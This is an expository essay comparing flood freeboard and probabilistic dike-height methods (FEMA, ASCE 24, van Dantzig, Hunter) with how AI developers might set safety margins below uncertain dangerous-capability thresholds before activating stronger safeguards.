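# Safety margins for uncertain dangerous-capability thresholds, compared with flood freeboard

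## The two problems and how they correspond

A homeowner who builds near a river has to decide how high to raise the lowest floor. Engineers have estimated how high a severe flood would reach, but the water may rise higher than that. Every extra foot costs money, but a floor that is too low will flood. A company that trains advanced AI models faces a similar decision. At some level of ability, a model could help someone cause a catastrophe unless the company has stronger protections in place. The company must decide when to switch those protections on without knowing exactly where that level is. Protections cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, but switching them on too late could do far more damage than switching them on too early.

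Flood planners and AI developers both need a safety margin, a distance they keep from their best estimate because it may be wrong. Flood standards often set this margin as freeboard, a fixed height added to the estimated flood level. AI developers have no equally settled practice for setting one.

### Base flood, BFE and freeboard

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) administers the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), the United States program that maps flood-prone land and makes flood insurance available in participating communities. The program's standard is the base flood, which FEMA's *Base Flood* defines as a flood with a 1% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any given year. It is commonly called the 100-year flood, which makes it sound rarer than it is. The chance of at least one such flood during a thirty-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

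The Base Flood Elevation (BFE) is the height of the water surface in the base flood. FEMA's *Base Flood Elevation (BFE)* directs readers to the Flood Insurance Rate Map, where the BFE appears as a plain number. But an older FEMA page, *base flood elevation*, describes it as a "computed elevation" to which floodwater "is anticipated to rise". Engineers derive it from models of the river or coast, so it can be wrong.

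The NFIP requires the lowest floor of a new building in a mapped flood hazard area to be at or above the BFE, according to *Benefits of Freeboard*, a fact sheet on the website of Morris County, New Jersey. A house with its lowest floor exactly at the BFE has no safety margin, and freeboard adds one. FEMA's *Freeboard* defines it as "a factor of safety usually expressed in feet above a flood level", which tends to compensate for "the many unknown factors" that could push water above the calculated height. FEMA's examples are wave action, bridge openings and the effect of urbanization on the watershed, where roofs and pavement shed rain that soil used to absorb. The Morris County fact sheet adds that bridge openings can clog with debris and that floods more severe than the base flood also occur. Freeboard therefore covers both errors in the estimated height of the base flood and floods larger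 than the base flood.

FEMA does not require freeboard under the NFIP, but states and communities may, and FEMA encourages them to adopt at least one foot. Communities keep a strip of land along a river, the floodway, clear enough to carry the base flood. They let owners build on the rest of the floodplain as long as the combined effect raises the water by no more than a set amount, normally one foot. The recommended foot of freeboard accounts for this rise. If owners build as much as the rules allow, the rise that planners foresaw uses up the whole foot and leaves no margin for waves or a blocked bridge. The *Glossary of terms* in a FEMA design guide gives 1 to 3 feet as a common freeboard for critical facilities, such as hospitals.

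Freeboard is simple to state and to check, since an inspector needs only the BFE and the floor's measured elevation. But a community that adopts two feet of freeboard will usually apply it at every site, whether the evidence for the BFE there is good or poor. Owners recover part of the cost of freeboard through lower insurance premiums.

### Thresholds, compute and safeguards

In AI, the counterpart of dangerous water is a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could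 significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

Safeguards are measures that keep such a model from causing harm. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone who stole them could use to run the model on suitable computers. Others work while people use the model. A developer can filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or limit access to vetted users.

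Writers on AI safety use "threshold" to mean either the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous or the level at which a company must act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the second sense, describing capability thresholds as levels "that trigger specific mitigation measures". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, likewise treated a threshold as "a trigger for shifting" to a higher standard of protection. A company chooses the level at which it must act, but the dangerous level depends on the model and the world. If the company acts only when a model reaches its best guess of the dangerous level, it leaves no margin, like a builder who sets a floor exactly at the base flood elevation (BFE). Here, "threshold" means the actual dangerous level, and the "base-case estimate" is the developer's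 single best estimate of it. The "trigger" is the measured level at which the developer must put the stronger safeguards in force.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so some rules instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is easy to count, and more of it has generally meant more capable models. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, however, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, suitable at best as a first filter. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a compute threshold can miss a small but dangerous model and catch large harmless ones.

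Effective compute is an attempt to fix this. It adjusts training compute for better methods, so that models built with different techniques can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's 2025 definition treats a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in performance the developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. In an example from the company's current policy, three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". That is just under one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), the natural unit for a margin on this scale. This unit is much less settled than the foot. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

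### Known odds and deep uncertainty

How to choose a safety margin depends on the kind of ignorance it has to allow for. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Aviation is a case of risk. Regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which the Frontier Model Forum says they can do because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Engineers can use such data to calculate the margin needed to meet that target.

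RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for a different condition, in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The location of a dangerous-capability threshold fits this description well because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate odds. Anthropic acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

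The parties also disagree on thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three leading companies had written about cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds described what a model can do, such as automating attacks from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's described a result, "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could pass OpenAI's lower cyber threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category. These differences do not prove that the companies disagree about the facts, since some may come from different ideas of what a threshold is for. Still, when Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the thresholds into a common unit of expected yearly harm, they had to supply many of the cyber inputs themselves, as illustrations, and they found the evidence on biological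 weapons too thin to support a number.

People also disagree about values. The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that used the legal figures could easily place the threshold lower than one that used OpenAI's.

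Flood risk falls somewhere between aviation risk and AI risk in how well past data can predict it. A long river record is enough to estimate the odds of flooding under past conditions, but not to predict how much of the watershed people will pave over or how the climate will change during the life of a house. Flood practice is a more useful comparison for AI than aviation is, because the homeowner shares some of the AI developer's uncertainty.

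### What corresponds to what

The table pairs the parts of the two decisions.

| Raising a house | Switching on stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Flood level: the height the water actually reaches | The dangerous-capability threshold, where it actually lies |
| BFE: the estimated height of the base flood | Base-case estimate of the threshold |
| Floor height | Trigger |
| Freeboard: the distance from the BFE up to the floor | Safety margin: the distance from the base-case estimate down to the trigger |
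| Cost of extra height | Cost of running stronger safeguards before the model needs them, including delay and lost legitimate uses |
| Flood damage | Severe harm from a model that has passed the threshold without the safeguards |

The fourth row can be confusing because the safe direction is reversed. A house is safer when its floor is higher than the estimated water level, but a developer is safer when its trigger is lower than the estimated threshold, because models grow more capable over time and will then reach the trigger first. Suppose the BFE is 100 feet and the community requires two feet of freeboard, which puts the floor at 102 feet. If the water reaches 103 feet, the house has a foot of water in it. Now suppose a developer's base-case estimate puts the threshold at 100 units of effective compute, and a margin of one order of magnitude sets the trigger at 10 units. If the true threshold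 is 5 units, every model between 5 and 10 units is dangerous and lacks the stronger safeguards. In both cases, the margin fails when the estimate is wrong in the unsafe direction by more than the margin. The arithmetic differs only in the direction of the margin and in its form, which is a height for the homeowner and a ratio for the developer.

A developer can also gain a margin by building stronger safeguards than the estimate calls for. Anthropic's 2025 policy required security against non-state thieves for a model that could help novices with weapons. Protecting such a model against state-level attackers as well would have added a margin without changing the trigger. The closest equivalent in a house is flood-resistant material below the BFE, which limits the damage once water gets in.

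Activating safeguards early and making them strong protect against different mistakes. An early trigger helps if the model is more capable than its tests showed, but it does little if attackers can defeat the safeguards. Strong safeguards don't help if they are switched on too late. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, covers both kinds of mistake. It calls for developers to include a safety margin that accounts for capability gains after an assessment, tests that fail to show a model's full capabilities, and safeguards that people circumvent or disable. These factors closely resemble the waves, bridges and pavement on FEMA's list, but FEMA specifies its margin in feet, while the code calls only for one "appropriate for the systemic risk".

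Later sections calculate the margin as the distance of the trigger below the estimated threshold, because that distance can be measured on a scale, as freeboard is measured in feet. There is no agreed scale for the strength of safeguards. Stronger safeguards still provide a margin, and a developer may well want both these and a lower trigger.

The remaining question is how large the margin should be and on what basis to set it. A developer could copy the flood standards and fix an amount in advance, say one order of magnitude of effective compute for every model. This is easy to announce and audit, but the amount may have little to do with how uncertain the estimate is. The developer could instead calculate the margin by assigning probabilities to the possible locations of the threshold and weighing the burden of early safeguards against the harm of late ones. That would fit the margin to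 the evidence if the probabilities are reliable. A third option is robust decision-making (RDM), which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future. A developer using RDM would test many margins against many sets of assumptions and prefer one that does acceptably in most of them, even if it is the best choice in none.

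## How a flood standard sets a building height

A required floor height such as "BFE plus two feet" is the sum of a flood elevation that engineers calculate for each site and a margin that an ordinance or building code fixes in advance.

### From river records to a BFE

The best evidence about a river's floods comes from a stream gauge that has run for decades. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes the highest water level and largest flow at each of its gauges every year. Engineers fit a curve to these yearly peak flows, which gives the chance that a year's largest flow will exceed any given size. The standard curve in the United States is the log-Pearson type III distribution, whose shape depends on the average, spread and lopsidedness of the record. The base flood is the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. Even an 80-year record contains, on average, less than one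 flood that large, so engineers estimate the base flood from the part of the curve with the fewest data.

Many stretches of river have no gauge. According to *Inland Flooding*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report *Mapping the Zone*, only about 30% of detailed mapping studies estimated the size of the base flood from statistics of past peak flows. Another 48% simulated the runoff from rainfall, and 22% used regression equations, which predict the size of a flood from features such as the area that drains into the river.

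The next step converts flow into height. Surveyors measure cross-sections of the channel and floodplain, including bridges and embankments that hold water back. Engineers judge by eye how rough the bed and banks are, using tables and photographs as guides. A hydraulic model then calculates the height the base flood would reach at each cross-section, which is the BFE. Mapmakers extend the water surface sideways until it meets the ground, which marks the edge of the floodplain.

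*Mapping the Zone*, a National Research Council report, estimates how accurate a BFE could be at best. It uses 31 gauges in North Carolina and Florida with an average of 54 years of data. The report fits a frequency curve directly to the yearly peak heights, which removes the hydraulic model as a source of error, and calculates the error in the 100-year height that comes from the short record alone. The standard error averaged about one foot and ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 feet at 30 of the gauges. At the other, Hominy Creek, a couple of unusually large floods raised it to 5.6 feet. The report calls these results indicative because the sample was small and covered only two states. It also treats them as a lower bound on the error in a real BFE, which is larger still where there is no gauge.

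At a well-measured site, the standard error of the estimated flood height is about one foot, so a typical freeboard of one to three feet equals about one to three standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true height of the base flood will be more than a foot above the estimate about one time in six, and more than two feet above it about 3% of the time. Estimates for some sites are much less certain. On the Swannanoa River at Biltmore, North Carolina, 78 years of records put the 100-year flood height at 22.65 feet above the gauge's zero point, with confidence limits of 19.54 and 27.30 feet. The upper limit is 4.65 feet above the estimate, more than a three-foot freeboard would cover. On coastal maps, FEMA also rounds the base flood elevation to the nearest whole foot, which can reduce the margin by up to six inches.

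### Why a foot buys different protection in different places

Even if every BFE were exact, a foot of freeboard would not give every house the same protection. Suppose the yearly chance that water rises more than *h* feet above the BFE is

P(*h*) = 1% × e^(−*h*/λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the increase in height that cuts the chance by a factor of e, about 2.7. A much rarer flood is only slightly higher than the base flood where λ is small, as on a wide plain where extra water spreads out, but much higher where λ is large. The table gives the yearly chance of water above the floor at two sites.

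| Freeboard | λ = 1 foot | λ = 3 feet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1 foot | 0.37% | 0.72% |
| 2 feet | 0.14% | 0.51% |
| 3 feet | 0.05% | 0.37% |

The house at the second site needs three feet of freeboard to get the protection that one foot gives at the first. Over a thirty-year mortgage, one foot reduces the chance of water above the floor from 26% to about 10% at the first site, where λ is 1 foot, but only to about 19% at the second, where λ is 3 feet.

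Engineers can estimate λ from the gap between the 10-year and 100-year flood levels. The yearly chance of flooding falls tenfold across that gap, so the gap equals λ times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3λ. FEMA's early flood studies published ten times the gap, in feet, as the Flood Hazard Factor. *Evaluation of the National Flood Insurance Program's Building Standards* (Jones, Coulbourne and colleagues, 2006), a study for FEMA, cited a review of 100 streams in one state with factors between 10 and 100, which correspond to gaps of 1 to 10 feet and values of λ from about 0.4 to 4.3 feet. One foot of freeboard would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1% on the stream with the lowest factor, but only to 0.8% on the stream with the highest.

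The exponential curve is a simplification, but it fits average river data well in the range that matters for houses. Jones and colleagues used national average ratios between the depths of floods of different rarity. For a river 24 feet deep in the base (100-year) flood, those ratios put the 10-year flood about 7.5 feet lower and the 500-year flood about 5 feet higher. An exponential curve fitted to the 10-year and 100-year levels puts the 500-year flood 5.2 feet higher. The design guide *Making Critical Facilities Safe from Flooding* advises designers to compare flood levels at each site, because the difference between the 100-year flood and rarer ones can be extreme in some places and slight in others.

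Errors in the BFE matter more where λ is small, which is also where a foot of freeboard reduces risk the most. If engineers set the BFE a foot too low, a house built exactly to it has a 2.7% yearly chance of flooding where λ is 1 foot and a 1.4% chance where λ is 3 feet.

A fixed margin of a factor of ten in effective compute would have a similar problem. It would be ample if a developer could estimate the threshold to within a factor of three, but too small if the estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred.

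### Who requires freeboard

The federal minimum includes no freeboard. Away from coastal waves, the NFIP measures to the top of the lowest floor, so a building at the minimum height has the structure under its floor in the water during the base flood. In the damage tables that Jones and colleagues used, a one-story house without a basement loses 9% of its value when water just reaches the top of the floor, and 22% when the water is two feet deep. On coasts exposed to high waves, the NFIP measures to the bottom of the lowest beam instead. In 2006, Jones and colleagues recommended that the NFIP require at least one foot of freeboard for all new construction in mapped flood hazard areas.

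Most freeboard requirements come from building codes, which take effect when a state or locality adopts them. Since 2006, the International Building Code has relied on ASCE 24, the American Society of Civil Engineers' flood design standard. Outside the wave zones, the code's minimum for most buildings is BFE plus one foot, according to slides by FEMA (2023). The most critical buildings need BFE plus two feet or the 500-year flood level, whichever is higher. The 2009 edition of the International Residential Code added one foot for houses in coastal areas where waves can do serious damage.

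Levees have a larger fixed margin than the one foot that codes require for a house. Under the federal rule 44 CFR 65.10, which FEMA's *Modeling and Mapping Non-Accredited Levees* (2021) summarizes, a river levee normally needs at least three feet above the BFE before FEMA will accredit it for its flood maps, though two feet is enough in some situations. A coastal levee must rise one foot above the 1% wave or the highest point waves reach as they run up, whichever is higher. A small shortfall does more harm at a levee than at a house. A foot of water in a one-story house destroys about 14% of the building's value, while a foot of water over a levee can breach it and flood everyone behind it at once. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many levees, has moved away from fixed freeboard and toward calculated probabilities in its own designs.

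### The federal standard and its revocations

In January 2015, President Obama created the Federal Flood Risk Management Standard for construction that the federal government pays for. It covered new buildings, substantial improvements and repairs of substantial damage. As FEMA's *Updates to Floodplain Management and Protection of Wetlands Regulations* (2024) explains, an agency could choose among three main methods of setting the flood level:

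- **Climate-informed science:** estimate current and future flooding at the site from the best available water data and climate science.
- **Added feet:** add two feet to the BFE, or three feet for critical projects.
- **The 500-year flood:** use the level of the flood with a 0.2% chance of being equaled or exceeded in any year.

These methods can give very different heights at the same site. The exponential curve places the 500-year flood 1.6λ above the BFE, which is 1.6 feet where λ is 1 foot and 4.8 feet where λ is 3 feet. Adding two feet to the BFE is therefore stricter than using the 500-year flood where λ is 1 foot, but much weaker where λ is 3 feet. USGS's *Hypothetical Riverine Floodplain Diagram* likewise comes with a warning that the order of the three levels varies from site to site. FEMA preferred the climate-informed method and planned to use the others where data were lacking.

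The standard was in force for only part of the following decade. President Trump revoked it in August 2017, before FEMA had put it into effect, and President Biden reinstated it in May 2021. FEMA applied parts of it from 2022 and issued a full rule in July 2024, which took effect that September. Trump revoked the standard again on January 20, 2025. FEMA (2025) announced that it had stopped applying the standard to its projects as of March 25. It now uses the 100-year flood level for ordinary projects and the 500-year level for critical ones such as hospitals and fire stations, and adds no extra height to either.

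The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more slowly, proposing in July 2026 to rescind most of its 2024 rule, which had raised construction standards for housing that it finances or insures in floodplains. According to Orrick's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain standard* (2026), HUD estimated that the change would save $4.5 million to $85 million a year in construction costs. HUD argued that builders would otherwise pass these costs on to low- and moderate-income homebuyers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Rescinds Flood Rule that Saves Homes, Lives and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) objected that the same households would bear much of the flood damage. It also noted that FEMA had not yet proposed a rule to formally repeal its own 2024 regulation. HUD's change was still a proposal when comments were due on September 8, according to Common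 Dreams' *Critics Decry Trump HUD's Proposed Rollback of Flood Protections for Low-Income Homes* (2026).

The dispute is mainly about who should pay for a margin and how much future flooding it should allow for. Better estimates of the BFE would not settle either question.

### From added feet to rarer floods

While the federal standard came and went, the engineering profession changed its own method. ASCE publishes both ASCE 7, which sets the forces a building must withstand, and ASCE 24, which covers flood-resistant design, including how high a building must be. In May 2023, it rewrote the flood chapter of ASCE 7 in a supplement to the 2022 edition. Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick (2024), in *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads*, criticized the old practice of adding a fixed freeboard to the BFE as "not risk-based". They wrote that it had given inconsistent protection, depending on the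 terrain and on whether a site had waves. It also applied only within the 100-year floodplain, so a house just outside was not required to have any flood protection. They showed two recently built houses outside the floodplain that Hurricane Michael badly damaged in 2018.

The supplement bases the design flood on how important the building is. Minor structures must still withstand the 100-year flood, but most buildings must now withstand the 500-year flood, and more important categories the 750-year or 1,000-year flood. Earlier editions doubled the calculated flood force in coastal zones with damaging waves, which made buildings stronger but left the assumed water level unchanged. The supplement drops the doubling because the rarer design flood already provides that safety.

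ASCE 24-24, the 2024 edition of the flood design standard, applies the same idea to floor heights. A designer finds the level of the 500-year, 750-year or 1,000-year flood, depending on the building's class. On the coast, the designer adds 50 years of sea level rise at no less than the historical rate. The building must meet the higher of this level and the height the community requires.

Coulbourne, Mandrick and Reeder (2025), in *Major Revisions to ASCE 24*, gave the example of an ordinary Gulf Coast building with a BFE of 13 feet. A community that requires one foot of freeboard would put the floor at 14 feet. Under the new method, the 500-year flood with its waves reaches 18.1 feet, and sea level rise brings the total to 18.9 feet, which increases the margin above the BFE from one foot to almost six.

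Under ASCE 24-24, the rarer flood sets the building height unless the community's minimum, which still uses added feet, is higher. In principle, using the rarer flood gives every ordinary building the same 0.2% yearly chance of flooding, whatever the local value of λ.

The new method's weakness is that it relies on the 500-year flood, which engineers know much less about than the 100-year flood. The French Broad River at Asheville has 85 years of records, the longest that the National Academies committee studied. The confidence interval for its 100-year flow runs from the best estimate for a 50-year flood to the best estimate for a 180-year flood. For the 500-year flow, it runs from a 200-year to a 1,000-year flood. Unlike freeboard, the new method adds no margin for error in the estimated flood height, so a community that wanted one would have to add feet to the 500-year level.

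Adoption is also incomplete. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Flood Resistant Design and Construction, ASCE/SEI 24-24* states that the NFIP does not require the new standard, but communities may adopt it. Supporters of the standard have submitted it for the 2027 International Building Code.

### Whether the extra height pays

In a 2006 evaluation, Jones and colleagues tested in detail whether freeboard is worth its cost. They designed foundations for four house types under 16 combinations of flood depth, current, waves and erosion, with floors at the BFE and one to four feet above it, for a total of 1,500 combinations. They compared the cost of the extra height with the damage it would prevent to the building and its contents over 30 years, discounting future savings at 7% a year in the main analysis.

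The cost depended mostly on the foundation. Each foot of freeboard added about 0.25% to 0.5% to the cost of a house on piles or masonry piers, 0.8% to 1.5% on crawlspace walls, and 0.8% to 3% on compacted fill. The City of Mandeville's *Benefits and Costs of Freeboard* (2017) updated the study's figures for a 2,000-square-foot house to $890 a foot on concrete block piers and $4,470 a foot on fill.

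Jones and colleagues also calculated the most an owner could spend on freeboard and still break even. In coastal areas with damaging waves, the limit for one to four feet was an extra 3% to 6% of the cost of the house, and up to 14% in some cases. Almost any foundation suited to those areas would pay for itself. Elsewhere, the limit was only 0.5% to 2%, with some cases reaching 3% to 6%. Freeboard on piers or piles usually cost less than this limit, but freeboard on fill often cost more, with four feet costing 3% to 11%. The benefit was also smaller where the Flood Hazard Factor was high because each foot there prevents fewer floods, as the exponential curve predicts.

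These results probably understate the value of freeboard, because the main analysis left out cleanup, temporary housing and lost work. In a separate test, each 1% of the building's cost in monthly displacement expenses raised the ratio of benefits to costs by about 10%. In a 2008 supplement, FEMA included displacement costs and used real flood data from four locations. One and two feet of freeboard were cost-effective in almost every case, and three or four feet in some. But all four locations were on the coast, and some of FEMA's totals counted lower insurance premiums as well as avoided damage. The 2006 figures are the better guide for a house on a river, and they support adding a foot or two strongly for houses on piers and less strongly for houses on fill.

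### What a fixed rule does well

ASCE 24-24 takes more expertise to apply than a fixed number of feet, which takes almost none. Published studies often give the 500-year level but almost never the 750-year or 1,000-year level, so the standard contains scaling factors and nine procedures, depending on which data exist. Its committee helped develop an online calculator so that designers and local officials could find the required height.

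A fixed rule, such as two feet of freeboard for every house, also gives developers much less to dispute than a margin calculated for each site. If margins were calculated by site, a developer who wanted a lower floor could hire an engineer to produce a lower estimate of λ or the rate of sea level rise, and a small town's building department might have nobody able to challenge the calculation. With a fixed rule, the community can have the technical argument once, when it adopts the rule, before any particular owner's money is at stake.

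Simplicity alone would not justify a badly wrong margin, but an extra foot of height is cheap to add during construction. If a town requires two feet at a site where one would do, the owner of a house on piers wastes less than 1% of the house's cost. If the extra foot added a tenth to the cost of the house, the town would have good reason to study each site first. A fixed margin for AI safeguards would likewise be easiest to defend if switching them on too early did much less harm than switching them on too late.

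## Calculating a margin from probabilities

A town can accept a rough margin when an extra foot of height is cheap. Raising the sea dikes around central Holland costs far more, and a flood there would be ruinous, so in the 1950s the Dutch government had good reason to calculate how high to build them. The method it received weighs the cost of building higher against the expected cost of floods. Later methods also calculate a margin for uncertainty about how high the water will be.

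### Van Dantzig's dike

On February 1, 1953, a North Sea storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Before then, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018), the Dutch had mostly built dikes about three feet above the highest recorded flood, which amounts to a fixed freeboard. After the flood, the government's Delta Commission asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam for advice, and David van Dantzig studied there how high the dikes should be.

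Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, started from fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland. They followed the exponential flood curve closely and showed no sign of an upper limit, so the sea has some chance of overtopping any dike, however high. He looked for the height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of all future floods. The calculation uses these quantities:

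- X is the height added to the existing dike, in meters.
- k is the cost of each added meter, and I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work.
- p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea overtops the dike at its present height.
- α is the rate at which that chance falls with height. After the dike rises by X, the chance is p₀e^(−αX), so 1/α is the same quantity as λ in the flood curve.
- V is the value of everything behind the dike, all of which van Dantzig assumed a flood would destroy.
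- δ is the yearly interest rate as a decimal, such as 0.02 for 2%.

The expected loss in any one year is p₀Ve^(−αX). A fund that pays this amount every year out of its interest must hold p₀Ve^(−αX)/δ. The total cost is therefore

I₀ + kX + p₀Ve^(−αX)/δ

An extra meter of dike costs k and shrinks the fund at a rate of αp₀Ve^(−αX)/δ. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, and solving for X gives

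X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V / (δk))

Van Dantzig wrote the interest rate as a percentage, so his own version has an extra factor of 100.

His most pessimistic inputs for central Holland were α = 2.6 per meter, p₀ = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders per meter and an interest rate of 2% after subtracting the growth of wealth. With these inputs, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 118 and X is 1.8 meters. Because of the logarithm, doubling V adds only 0.27 meters to X, and a tenfold increase adds less than one meter. An error in α matters more. If α were half as large, meaning the chance of flooding fell half as fast with height, X would rise to 3.1 meters.

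Van Dantzig admitted that several inputs were "rather badly known", and he allowed for that uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs rather than by adding a separate height. His full calculation also allowed for dikes that sink relative to the sea, and it doubled V to cover human lives and other losses without a market price. With every input at its worst realistic value, the calculation gave an increase in dike height of 2.48 meters, from 4.25 to 6.73 meters above the reference level. (A modern rerun in *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) gave 2.35 meters.) Van Dantzig considered that combination of inputs too pessimistic, so he tried several more reasonable combinations and settled on a height of about 6.00 meters.

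The margin for uncertainty is therefore hard to find in his answer. Van Dantzig's 1954 version of the paper mentions that engineers traditionally used a safety factor of three, which they could apply here to the chance of flooding. Multiplying p₀ by three adds (ln 3)/α to the height, or 0.42 meters, whatever the other inputs are. An engineer could have stated that margin openly and argued about it. Van Dantzig observed that part of the final decision "hides itself" in the choice of constants, and he thought that the authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor for human lives.

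Van Dantzig assumed that engineers would periodically restore a sinking dike to its original height, and so to the same yearly chance of flooding. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, objected that in a growing economy this chance should fall over time, because the expected loss from flooding rises as the property behind the dike grows in value. Van Dantzig also treated damage crudely, assuming none until water tops the dike and total loss afterward.

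### Hunter's allowance for sea-level rise

Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes would sink about 0.7 meters per century relative to the sea, and called the figure very uncertain. *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (Hunter 2012) replaced the single figure with a probability distribution. Hunter's "allowance" is the height by which an owner must raise a structure to keep the expected number of floods the same as before the sea rose. Unlike van Dantzig's formula, it needs no costs or property values, because it preserves the existing level of protection, whether or not that level was right.

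Suppose the sea rises by m + u, where m is the mean projection and u is the unknown error in it. On the exponential curve, the rise multiplies the number of floods by e^((m+u)/λ). Raising the structure by a height *a* divides the number by e^(a/λ). The two effects cancel on average when

e^(a/λ) = e^(m/λ) × E[e^(u/λ)]

where E means the average over all possible values of u. If u follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, that average is e^(σ²/(2λ²)). Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

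allowance = m + σ²/(2λ)

The second term is the margin for uncertainty, which is needed because an unexpectedly high sea adds more floods than an unexpectedly low one prevents. With λ at 0.1 meters, a sea 0.2 meters higher than expected causes 7.4 times as many floods, while a sea 0.2 meters lower causes about a seventh as many. If the two are equally likely, the average is 3.8 times the number at the expected sea level.

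With a mean rise of 0.5 meters and λ of 0.1 meters, the allowance is 0.7 meters when σ is 0.2 meters and 1.3 meters when σ is 0.4 meters. Doubling σ quadruples the part of the allowance that covers uncertainty, from 0.2 to 0.8 meters. A community that always added 0.2 meters to the mean rise would have enough allowance in the first case but would be 0.6 meters short in the second.

The margin also depends on the site. Hunter estimated λ at 0.06 meters in Sydney and 0.12 meters in Fremantle, on Australia's west coast, so the same uncertainty about the sea requires twice as large a margin in Sydney as in Fremantle. The method has moved from research into official projections, and Britain's Met Office provides allowances of this kind for years from 2040 onward in *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances*.

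### When the tail decides the answer

Hunter wrote that once someone has chosen the distribution of sea-level rise, the rest of the derivation is "entirely objective". But that choice greatly affects the allowance. He used two projections for the 21st century. The first, from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gave an average allowance of 0.69 meters across 198 sites around the world. The second, which drew on later research, gave 1.44 meters. Hunter found it difficult to say how much weight each deserved.

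Even two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can give different allowances. In the example with σ of 0.4 meters, most of the allowance comes from rises about 1.6 meters (σ²/λ) above the mean, or four standard deviations. A normal distribution puts the chance of a higher rise at about one in 30,000, and no sea-level expert can vouch for a probability that small. Hunter preferred a raised-cosine distribution, which looks like a bell curve but drops to zero at fixed limits, because physics probably limits how fast the sea can rise. With the same mean and σ, it gives an allowance of 1.04 meters, compared with 1.3 for the normal distribution.

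With a heavy enough tail, meaning one in which very large rises are not improbable enough, the formula gives no finite answer. The average it needs contains the factor e^(u/λ), which grows tenfold with every 0.23 meters of extra rise when λ is 0.1 meters. The probabilities must shrink faster than that for the average to be finite. A normal distribution passes this test because its tail eventually shrinks faster than any exponential. Suppose instead that the tail shrinks like e^(−u/s), where s is some fixed height. Large rises then contribute to the average in proportion to

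e^(u/λ) × e^(−u/s) = e^(u(1/λ − 1/s))

If s is at least as large as λ, these contributions never shrink toward zero, so their sum is infinite and no height can keep the expected number of floods from rising. A tail that shrinks like a power of u, such as 1/u⁴, makes the sum infinite at every site.

The infinity is partly an artifact of the exponential curve, which lets the number of floods per year grow without limit, even though land that is permanently under water cannot flood more often. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (Buchanan, Kopp and colleagues, 2015) avoids the infinity by leaving out floods more frequent than one every other day. It also replaces the normal distribution with 10,000 simulated values of local sea-level rise for each site. Neither change addresses the case of a planner who does not fully trust the simulations.

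Their solution lets the planner state a degree of confidence, β, between 0 and 1. The calculation gives the experts' distribution a weight of β and puts the remaining 1 − β on a single worst case, the 99.9th percentile of the same projections. For a structure in Boston whose yearly chance of flooding must average its present 1% from 2020 to 2100, the allowance is 1.6 meters at full confidence and 2.5 meters at zero confidence. The allowance is already halfway between those values at 92% confidence, and it reaches 2.4 meters at 50%.

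Doubt in the other direction has much less effect. Buchanan and colleagues also considered a skeptic who sees a 90% chance that the sea will not rise at all and a 10% chance that the experts are right. In Boston, that skeptic should still add about half the allowance that someone fully confident in the experts would add.

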